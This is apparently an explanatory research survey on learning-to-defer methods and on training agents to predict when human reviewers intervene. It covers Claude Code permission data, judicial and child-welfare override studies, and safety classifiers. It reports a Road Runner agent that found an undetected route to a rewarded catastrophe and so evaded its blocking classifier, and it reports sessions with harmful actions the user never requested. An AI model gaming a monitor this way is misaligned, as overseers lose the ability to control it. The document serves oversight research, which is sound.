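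Verma and Nalisnick fix this by training *K* + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers, an approach known as *one-versus-all*. One of them estimates only the probability that the expert will be right, calculated from its score *g*⊥ as 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*⊥)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is still consistent, and the calibration error fell to 3.0%. However, the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

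*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) attributes the impossible estimates to a different cause. It proves that they arise with any loss of this family that treats deferral exactly like another class. The class probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's accuracy is a separate quantity that can be high or low whatever those probabilities are. Cao and colleagues therefore apply softmax to the classes alone and calculate the expert's accuracy with a different formula, which keeps the estimate from exceeding 1 and preserves the optimal decision.

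They compared the losses on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. In the condition below, the simulated expert was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the other 40.

| Loss | Errors of the pair | Cases the classifier kept | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | 24.1% | 60.3% | 18.7% |
| Verma and Nalisnick | 22.8% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | 22.5% | 92.6% | 5.6% |

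The model deferred on about 40% of cases when trained with the original loss and about 7% with the newest, yet the model and expert together made slightly fewer errors with the newest. The expert and the data were the same for every loss, so a cautious reviewer does not explain the extra deferrals. If a model trained on human data asks too often, the training method may be part of the cause, as well as the people who supplied the data.

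*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) takes the separation further. It uses a loss for estimating the class probabilities and each expert's accuracy separately, and bounds how much errors in these estimates can worsen the final decisions.

### Guarantees for models of limited size

Consistency assumes that the developer can choose from all possible functions, but any real model can represent only some of them. Mozannar and colleagues generated data for which a straight-line classifier and a straight-line deferral rule could together avoid every error. The earlier methods, including the consistent ones, did not find such a pair. They lacked *realizable consistency*, which guarantees that minimising the surrogate finds an error-free pair whenever the model can represent one.

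The difference becomes visible when the expert is right and the model gives deferral the entire share, so that *p*⊥ is 1 and *p_y* is 0. The decision is correct. Yet Mozannar and Sontag's loss is infinite, because its first term still demands that the classifier know the answer. Mozannar and colleagues replace the two logarithms with one:

−2 log( *p_y* + 1{*m* = *y*} · *p*⊥ ).

The new loss is the same whether the share goes to the correct class or to an expert who is right. On data where the best possible pair of linear models would have had a 7.5% error rate, the new loss led to 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and 11.2% for the slower exact method.

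Mozannar and colleagues point out that the classifier may do badly on the cases it passes on, because training does not require it to learn them. An agent trained this way could be least competent on the cases where it relies on its reviewer, which matters if the reviewer is away and the agent goes ahead alone. Adding a term to the loss can make the classifier learn every case, but the loss then no longer has its guarantee.

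Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that it is. The loss belongs to a larger family, and one member of that family has both guarantees for any penalty on deferring, including a penalty for each question.

The stronger guarantees made little difference to accuracy on real data. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the six losses that Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared all reached between 91.6% and 92.2%, but the share of tweets that the classifier handled itself ranged from 45% to 59%. This share varied more in Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), which extends the guarantees to several experts. On photographs of house numbers, the new loss reached 96.1% accuracy and two older ones reached 95.8% and 95.9%.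 The classifier handled 27% of the cases itself with the new loss, and 79% and 65% with the older ones. None of these experiments penalised deferral, so there was little to push the losses towards the same deferral rate. A developer who wants to limit demands on a reviewer's time has to add a penalty for deferring.

The 2025 work also covers the case where the model is already trained and only the deferral rule must be learned, which is closer to the situation of a company building an agent on an existing language model. Both guarantees hold with one model and one reviewer, but the proofs for more experts require further assumptions, such as that at most one expert is right on any given case.

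### Choosing what the expert sees

In all of this work, the information available to the expert is fixed. But an agent that asks for help can often choose what to show the expert, such as a test result or the contents of a file. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both the expert and the extra information to provide, which may take resources to obtain.

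The obvious approach of multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information can lead to the wrong expert. Suppose the expected cost of asking expert A is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while expert B's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without the information. One natural version of the multiplied loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs. A's score is 0.60 because it includes the cost of an option nobody would use. B's score is 0.40, so the system chooses B.

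Montreuil and colleagues propose a consistent loss that uses one expert's unaided answers as a reference. For every other option, the system learns one error rate for cases where the reference is right and another for cases where it is wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and an option is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. Some training cases may lack the extra information, but every case still needs the correct answer and the experts' unaided answers.

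*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets a system ask an expert for an answer and then correct it before giving its own. This could reduce errors, but the system is then consulting the expert rather than deferring to them.

### What the theory needs and what a log contains

The standard guarantees assume that each training case includes both the expert's answer and the correct one. They also assume that the expert does not change. Madras and colleagues call the human decision-maker a fixed, unknown black box, and the later proofs also treat the expert as fixed. Intervention records meet few of these conditions.

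| What the theory assumes | What an intervention record contains |
|---|---|
| The case as the model sees it | The situation and the proposed action, if the logging was detailed enough |
| The expert's answer on every case | A replacement after an override, only an objection after a bare refusal, and often nothing after silence |
| The truth on every case | Usually only the reviewer's decision |
| Independent cases from one fixed source | Steps in a session, which depend on earlier steps and interventions |
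| An expert who does not change | Often several reviewers, whose skill and attention vary |

A log does not need to record what the reviewer knew, because the theory allows the expert to use private information that is missing from the training data.

Developers can sometimes fill in an expert's missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag had correct labels for 50,000 images without the expert's answers, and had both for another 5,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the expert would err, and used its predictions to fill in the missing answers. The final system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the expert alone. But the expert had not chosen which images to answer. In a log, reviewers intervene when something catches their attention, so the cases they answer differ from the others. They have usually seen the agent's proposal first, and might have decided differently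 without it.

The missing truth is a more serious problem. Mozannar and colleagues keep the truth separate from the expert's answer. In their chest X-ray example, the truth could come from the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert is a single radiologist who took no part in it. A developer who has only a log may treat the reviewer's decision as the truth. Then *m* = *y* on every case, *a*(*x*) is always 1, and deferring never leads to a recorded error. If asking carries no penalty, the optimal rule is to ask every time.

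If asking is penalized, the optimal rule becomes Chow's rule with agreement in place of accuracy. The model acts when it can predict what the reviewer would decide, and asks when it cannot. For the patients with unpigmented lesions, the doctor's accuracy would appear to be 100% in the data instead of 45%. The model would repeat the doctor's mistakes without asking if it could predict the doctor's answers, and would hand these patients over if it could not, even though its own answers are better.

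Reviewers also change over time. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new ones, so a log may mix one person's habits from different stages. Deferral may also change how carefully people decide. Some recent methods relax the theory's assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the experts to vary and uses feedback only on the option the system chose. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a system learns how accurate a fixed language model is from human feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. Both methods still need some feedback on whether the chosen answer was good, and a reviewer's silence is not a reliable source of it.

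The optimal rule still holds as a standard, because it is defined by probabilities and does not depend on how anyone collected the data. A consistent loss also keeps its guarantee, but only for the labels used in training, so a model trained on interventions learns to predict when people intervene, not when intervention is needed. Realizable consistency even becomes harmful if the reviewer's decision counts as the truth, because asking every time then produces no errors, and training can end there without violating the guarantee.

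A developer could meet most of the missing conditions for a random sample of steps. A reviewer would decide each step without seeing the agent's proposal, and someone else would determine which decision was right. The guarantees would then apply to cases like those in the sample, as long as the agent's work and its reviewers stayed the same.

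## Why an intervention does not show that one was needed

Before a reviewer can intervene, they have to look at what the agent is doing, judge it to be wrong, and act in time. The probability of an intervention at a given step is therefore a product:

P(intervention) = P(looks) × P(judges it wrong, having looked) × P(acts in time, having judged it wrong).

An intervention predictor estimates only the product. In the invented cases below, the product is always 10%.

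| Step | Looks | Judges it wrong | Acts in time | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the only copy of a file, late in a long session | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Gives a variable an odd name | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Sends an email to the wrong customer | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A predictor that assigns 10% to each step is perfectly calibrated, but an agent that relies on it will treat the deletion and the odd name the same way. The agent will ask about all three steps if its threshold for asking is 5%, and about none of them if the threshold is 15%.

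Most steps in a log have no intervention, and its absence is just as ambiguous. The reviewer may have looked and approved, may have been present without looking, or may not have been there. A developer can sometimes identify the last case. Claude Code, for example, logs the source of each decision, so the developer can exclude from training any step that no person decided. But the log does not show whether a person who approved a step reviewed it carefully.

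Coding agents often act without asking a human for approval. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover everything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command.

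### What people catch when a prompt asks them

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, the outlines it presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. This is plausible, but these rates cannot establish it. A perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. A plan also leaves more room for differences of taste than a command that lists the files in a folder, so a careful reviewer would reject more plans than commands.

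To tell whether users approve commands because they agree with them or because they aren't paying attention, one has to know which commands were dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

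A permission prompt waits for an answer, so the testers had time to act, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Most of the failures therefore probably happened because the testers did not look at the commands. Some testers may also have seen the danger and not cared, because they were working in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the results to explain why the automated check was becoming the default. The 13.6% figure is best read as evidence that human review can be very poor, since developers working on their own projects may catch considerably more.

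The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and about 5% of the 116 that it missed, so some commands were apparently hard for both to catch. If either a tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, 6 more than the classifier alone.

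Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. Still, the harmful actions in the manual-approval sessions went ahead even though people were supposed to approve them.

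Closer attention does not always help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. After researching the answers, they were more confident in them, even when they were wrong. In a separate experiment on 192 people, half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, but not overall. An approval that follows half an hour of checking may therefore reflect trust in the agent more than the merits of its action.

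### A thousand actions

A hypothetical example shows the effect on training data. An agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The reviewer refuses 30 actions, which matches the 3% refusal rate in Claude Code, and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the same share the testers caught.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Harmless | 27 | 953 | 980 |
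| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A model that predicted this reviewer's refusals perfectly would score 100% on a test set from the same log, but it would flag 30 actions and miss 17 of the 20 dangerous ones. The reviewer's approval is also almost no evidence that an action is safe, because 1.8% of approved actions are dangerous, compared with 2% of all actions. The 27 refusals of harmless actions may not be mistakes, since a user may want something done differently, but a model that learns from them learns mostly about the user's preferences.

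A real predictor outputs probabilities, so it can do better than the inattentive reviewer who supplied its labels. The reviewer refused about 14% of the dangerous actions and 3% of the harmless ones. If lapses of attention are random, a model that can distinguish the two kinds of action will assign a 14% probability of refusal to the dangerous ones and 3% to the rest. With a threshold of 10%, it would request approval for all 20 dangerous actions and none of the others. However, the developer has to set the threshold far below the level that the consequences of each kind of error would normally justify, and cannot tell from the log how far below.

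Attention that fades over a session is harder to deal with. Suppose the reviewer refuses 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 prompts, and the model can see how many prompts came before. It will correctly learn that a dangerous command is less likely to be refused late in the session. With the same 10% threshold, the agent will ask about the command in the first ten minutes but run it without asking three hours later. The developer could hide the number of earlier prompts from the model, but attention may also depend on things the model has to see, such as the length of a command. And if reviewers never notice a certain kind of danger, no threshold will separate those commands from safe ones.

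### Who interrupts, and why

Users can also interrupt Claude Code while it is working. The rates given earlier, 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones, do not show that the agent makes nearly twice as many mistakes for experienced users, because the two groups supervise it differently. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. People who approve each action beforehand have less reason to interrupt later, so the same mistake may appear as a refusal in a beginner's log and as an interruption in an expert's. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which case some of the extra interruptions do reflect a greater need.

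Some users interrupt because of the agent's pace, and such an interruption does not show that the agent should have asked them anything. In about 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. This figure is approximate because Claude inferred the reasons from the session records. People working with robots also step in when progress stalls.

A change in the number of interventions is equally hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent had improved, but its users may also have come to trust it more and watch it less. In the same study, people were involved in 87% of agent actions on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on complex tasks. Both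 figures are upper limits, because the classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Logs may therefore contain the fewest human decisions about the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

### What the blocked action would have done

When a reviewer refuses a command, nobody finds out what the command would have done. In the example of the folder of old reports, the user replaced a deletion with an archive. The archive may have worked well, but the deletion might also have been fine. Such data have *selective labels*, meaning that the decision itself determines whether the outcome is seen. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

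In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), *Y*\* is the true outcome, *Z* is 1 if the outcome could be observed and 0 if not, and the record contains only

*Y* = *Z* · *Y*\*.

For an action proposed by an agent, let *Y*\* be 1 if running it would cause harm, and let *Z* be 1 if the reviewer let it run. Harm is recorded only when both are 1, so a recorded 0 means either that the action ran and did no harm or that the reviewer blocked it. If reviewers stop every attempt to delete a live database, the record contains no harm from deleting live databases. A model trained to predict recorded harm would learn that such deletions are safe.

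The obvious correction, training only on actions that ran, works if the reviewer's choices depend only on information in the record. Usually they also depend on information the record lacks. For example, the model can't distinguish a folder deletion that a user approves because they know a backup exists from one that a user refuses because they remember that a colleague still needs the files.

Suppose 100 deletion commands look alike in the log. An attentive reviewer approves 60, of which 3 cause harm, and refuses 40, of which 20 would have caused harm. A model trained on the approved commands estimates the risk at 5%, but the true risk across all 100 is 23%. Without further assumptions, the log shows only that the risk is between 3%, if none of the refused commands would have caused harm, and 43%, if all of them would have.

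A careless reviewer who approves almost every action leaves few outcomes unknown. In the earlier example, the reviewer approved 970 of 1,000 actions, so only 3% of the outcomes are missing. A developer who traced what those 970 actions did would know that between 1.7% and 4.7% of all the actions were dangerous, whatever the other 30 would have done. A careless reviewer's refusals are weak evidence of danger, but the approvals provide plenty of evidence because they let any harm happen. The share of dangerous actions is less certain for the kinds of action that reviewers refuse most often, which are likely to include some of the most dangerous.

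D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that high stakes make careful evaluation of a new system essential but also more difficult. The data come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve, and a developer cannot responsibly run every refused action to see what happens.

### Overrides by bail judges

Field studies with outcome data give some idea of how often overrides help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges saw both the score and the recommendation, and could override the recommendation.

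A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people overall, or because they disagree about who is dangerous. For an agent that decides whether to escalate, the first reason corresponds to its threshold and the second to its confidence estimate. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants the same way will do exactly as well as the algorithm, while a judge with useful extra knowledge will do better.

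Some of those 80 defendants were in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. Simple limits on the missing outcomes were too wide to be useful: anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants would have offended. Angelova and colleagues instead used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them, and the change in misconduct from strict judges to lenient ones indicates how much there would be if everyone in a risk group were released.

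The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, so a person can add something that a risk score lacks.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for similar defendants and at similar risk scores, so nobody could have told them apart from the intervention records alone. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another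 defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A model trained on all the overrides would learn mostly from the weaker judges. A developer who wanted to train it only on the best tenth of judges would first need the outcomes that identify them.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model directly on judges' decisions to study the judges. They concluded that a key problem was judges responding to noise as if it were a signal. A model that accurately predicts such decisions will also reproduce the judges' responses to noise, as far as the noise is visible in the data.

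Overrides also depend on the reviewer's own situation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election become much more likely, shortly before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They return to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changes. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases with and without recommendations and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, so when a reviewer agrees with a proposal, the proposal may have caused the agreement.

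Bail is a relatively simple setting for such research because the law allows judges only one aim, to prevent misconduct before trial. A programmer who overrides an agent may care about correctness, style, speed and cost, so a measure based on only one of these would count some sensible overrides as errors.

### Overrides of faulty scores in child welfare

People did much better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect calls for an investigation. From August 2016, an algorithm helped them by scoring each case from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made some of the scores they saw wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and examined how staff had dealt with the faulty ones.

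Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Staff had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect, and the investigations suggest they were right. Among the investigated families in this range, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

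Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Staff investigated 66% of all marked cases, and still investigated 57% of those marked in error. The approval requirement may be part of the reason. It affects the last factor in the probability of an intervention, because a worker who sees that a recommendation is wrong may still decide that overriding it is not worth the trouble.

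The two studies are compatible. The judges were competing with an algorithm that worked, and most added noise to it. The hotline staff were correcting an algorithm that had received wrong data, and they could look up the right data themselves. They had also heard the call, and many had learned the job before the algorithm arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that all of this helped, but they cannot tell from their data which part mattered. The corrected score may also differ from a child's true risk. The services are a better test, but they depend on a social worker's decision and are known only for families whom staff chose to investigate.

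An override is more likely to be worth learning from if the reviewer had relevant information that the system lacked. But these are also the overrides from which a model has the most difficulty learning the right lesson. If its only input is the displayed score, it cannot distinguish between two cases with a score of 12 or learn why the worker chose to investigate one of them. The most it can learn is that staff often override scores of 12.

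### Reviewing approved actions and waiting for outcomes

The most direct remedy is to take a random sample of the actions that the reviewer approved and have someone examine them carefully. The sample has to be random because people who choose what to check will look where they already expect trouble. In the example of 1,000 actions, 17 of the 970 approved ones were dangerous, so an auditor would find one for about every 57 examined. At five minutes per action, finding each one would take nearly five hours. Dangerous actions may be much rarer in practice, and the time needed to find one would rise in proportion. A developer can reduce the work by checking all of the most suspicious actions and, say, a random one in twenty of the rest, then counting each dangerous action from the second group twenty times.

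Planted commands, like those in Anthropic's study, take less work to check because the developer already knows the right answer. They also let the developer estimate how many real dangers a reviewer misses. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of planted dangers and 3 real ones, there were probably about 22 real ones in total (3 / 0.136). This estimate is less reliable if the planted dangers don't closely resemble real ones. Frequent planted commands would also use up some of the attention they are meant to measure.

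A developer can also wait and record what happened later, such as whether someone undid a code change or a service failed. This measures consequences instead of opinions. But it can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the agent, and it is often unclear which of several hundred actions caused a failure. It also covers only actions that ran. A developer can sometimes run a refused command in a disposable copy of the project. This shows which files disappear, but not how a customer would have reacted to an email.

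### Several reviewers

If three reviewers each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they will catch about 36%. Reaching 90% would take 16 reviewers. These figures are optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss the same commands. The testers in Anthropic's study did worst on the commands that the classifier had also missed.

Differences between reviewers can also help with missing outcomes, as in Lakkaraju and colleagues' *contraction* method. Suppose one reviewer approves 95 of 100 actions and a stricter one approves 85 of 100 similar actions. The developer takes the lenient reviewer's 95 and has the model refuse the 10 it rates most dangerous. The remaining 85 all ran, so the developer can count the harm they did and compare it with the harm from the stricter reviewer's 85. The method works only if both reviewers receive similar cases, and it cannot test a model that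 refuses fewer actions than the lenient reviewer did.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, ask when such differences are enough to determine how accurate a model is across all cases, including those without an outcome. They show that this is possible in principle, but only under assumptions they call overly strong. Claude Code's logs would be a poor starting point, because its users work on their own projects and choose how closely to supervise. A company with a shared queue of approval requests could assign them to reviewers at random, which would do little harm if the reviewers are equally able to understand each request.

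When experts nearly always agree, a developer might trust their decisions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines observed outcomes with the decisions on which experts are consistent. In simulations, this worked better than the alternatives, except when the experts shared a bias. That exception matters for permission prompts because users approve 97% of them, and about 86% of the testers approved a dangerous command. A method that treated consistency as expertise would label commands safe when users had approved them out of habit.

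### Learning to defer from partial outcomes

The learning-to-defer methods in the previous section assume that every training case comes with the right answer. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) does not make this assumption. Its training data contain the situation, the action a person chose, and how well that action turned out. The system learns a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to leave the choice to a person.

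To estimate how a new policy would have done, they use *inverse propensity weighting*, which counts an outcome more heavily if the person rarely chose that action in similar situations. In the example of the 100 deletions, the reviewer approved 60%, so each approved deletion counts 1 / 0.6, or 1.67 times. The 3 harmful ones then stand for 5 in the full 100. If *r* is the reward from an action, *C* the cost of the person's time, and *d* the probability of leaving the decision to the person, the system tries to maximise the average of

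*d* · (*r* − *C*) + (1 − *d*) · (*π* / *π*₀) · *r*,

where *π* is the probability that the new policy chooses the recorded action and *π*₀ the probability that the person did. The first term is the reward if the person decides, and the second estimates the reward if the system does.

Gao and colleagues tested this on sentences labelled by five crowd workers, whose accuracy ranged from 64% to 93%. During training, they hid the outcomes of actions that nobody had chosen. They then used the true labels to score the results. The table shows the average reward minus the cost of the workers' time.

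| Cost per human decision | Workers alone | System alone | Trained together | Trained together, choosing the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

When the penalty for asking a human was low, the best results came from choosing both the right worker and the right moment to ask, and the system never sent a case to the least accurate worker. When the penalty was high, the system learned to stop asking. The method can therefore learn that one worker deserves more deference than another, which a model trained only to predict interventions cannot do, because it has no data on how decisions turned out.

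However, it depends on the demanding conditions that outcomes arrive immediately and that the person used no relevant information missing from the record. Gao and colleagues note that data alone generally cannot show whether the second condition holds. It fails in the deletion example, so the weighted estimate is still 5% when the true risk is 23%. The weighting corrects for how often the reviewer refused, but it assumes that the refused deletions were no more dangerous than the approved ones.

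The method also fails if people always choose the same action, because there are no outcomes from other actions to weight more heavily. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating such consistency as expertise where that is reasonable, and sending unfamiliar cases to a person. Treating consistency as expertise carries the same risk as before if people consistently click "approve".

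### Allowing for what the reviewer knew

If reviewers use information that the log lacks, a developer can assume a limit on how much that information affects their choices. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) takes this approach to deferral. It starts from the *nominal propensity*, the probability of the reviewer's choice as estimated from the log. The true probability also depends on the unlogged information, so it may be higher or lower. A *marginal sensitivity model* assumes that the true odds differ from the nominal odds by at most a factor Γ. The method then optimizes the deferral policy for the worst case within that range.

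In the deletion example, the nominal probability of approval is 60%, so the odds are 1.5. With Γ = 2, the true odds may be anywhere from 0.75 to 3, a probability between 43% and 75%. If the reviewer approved only 43% of harmful deletions, the 3 approved would imply 7 proposed, so the worst-case risk is 7%, still far below the true 23%. The reviewer was in fact good at spotting harmful deletions and approved only 3 out of 23. Those odds are 0.15, a tenth of the nominal odds, so with Γ = 10 the worst case is exactly 23%.

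So the better the reviewer's private information, the larger Γ has to be, and the less the log can establish. The right value can't be determined from the log. If Γ is too small, the guarantee is false. If it is very large, the worst case looks so bad that the system will leave nearly every such decision to a person. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) instead assumes a limit on how much average outcomes can differ between refused and approved cases that look alike. If refused deletions are at most four times as likely to cause harm as approved ones, the overall risk is at most 11%. Here the true factor is ten, so a limit of four would also be too low.

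*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* similarly concludes that if the decision-maker sees more than the record contains, the record can give only a range for how well an algorithm would do. An exact answer requires that the record contains everything relevant and that every kind of case had a real chance of approval. A developer who wants a narrower range has to collect new data, for instance by testing a random sample of refused deletions in disposable copies. If 10 of 20 were harmful, a limit of four times the harm rate among approved deletions would clearly be too low.

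## Models trained to predict when people step in

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues made an early attempt to hand a reviewer's job to a model trained on that reviewer's interventions. They tested it on the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. Two of the researchers acted as reviewers and watched every frame for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down. In Space Invaders they stopped the agent from shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner they tried to stop it from dying on the first level.

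These conditions were unusually good because the reviewers always looked, knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe, and could prevent one at the last moment without any skill at the game. The logged interventions therefore closely matched the cases where intervention was needed, which is rarely true in ordinary use.

Saunders and colleagues then let the classifier take over, with a blocking threshold they hoped was low enough to catch every catastrophe. Without a reviewer, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the classifier, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

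### Why the imitation weakened

An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier worked well at first and then failed. An agent can earn extra points in this game by dying at a precise moment, because it then replays part of the first level instead of moving on to the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent began moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no reviewer. The classifier presumably missed the danger because the corner looked different from other positions.

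A classifier of this kind learns from the situations that an agent got into while a person was watching. As the agent improves, it gets into different ones, a change known as *distribution shift*. Rewards make the problem worse. If the classifier blocks every catastrophe that earns reward except those it cannot detect, the agent may eventually find the remaining ones by trial and error, without any intention to deceive. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a person could return occasionally to label new situations, but they did not test this.

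The reviewers' mistakes also contributed. After the failure, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. Retraining the classifier reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. This is a single before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that the first classifier had learned some of its reviewers' errors. The repair was quick because anyone who looked at a frame again could see the right label.

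A competent agent makes few mistakes for a classifier to learn from. In Pong, the reviewers took 0.8 seconds per frame, and about one frame in 166 contained an attempted catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe in about one frame in 100,000. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

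In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to collect better training examples with less human time. Their agent had to cross a small island without stepping into the water. They trained one classifier on interventions on an ordinary reinforcement learner, and another on interventions on an agent that planned its moves with a learned model of the island. They think the planning agent exposed the second classifier to a better range of situations. After 1,000 labelled steps, the first classifier agreed with the reviewer on 78% of test steps and the second on 89%.

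Both classifiers performed worse in use than on their test sets. The first caught 96% of the dangerous moves in its test set, yet the ordinary agent ended up in the water 157 times during training, compared with 188 without a classifier. The second caught every dangerous move in its test set, but the planning agent ended up in the water 22 times, down from 100. Examples collected while a person is watching may be a poor guide to how a classifier will perform once the person has left.

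### Learning from 20 web users

Guo and colleagues applied the idea to language models and replaced the researchers with ordinary users. Their dataset, CowCorpus, records 20 people each completing 20 web tasks with an agent's help. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the other ten. The agent ran in a browser extension that highlighted each proposed action, and the user could let the agent continue, pause it or take over. The 400 recordings contain 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people.

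Some participants stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was repeating actions without making progress. Some did so because the agent had ignored a preference, or because they hadn't thought to mention one until they saw what it was doing. Others took over because a drop-down menu or captcha was too difficult for the agent. The participants fell into four groups.

| Style | When they stepped in | What they did next |
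|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom, usually late in the task | Tended to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often, relatively late | Regularly swapped control with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Consistently handed control back |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | Let the agent finish |

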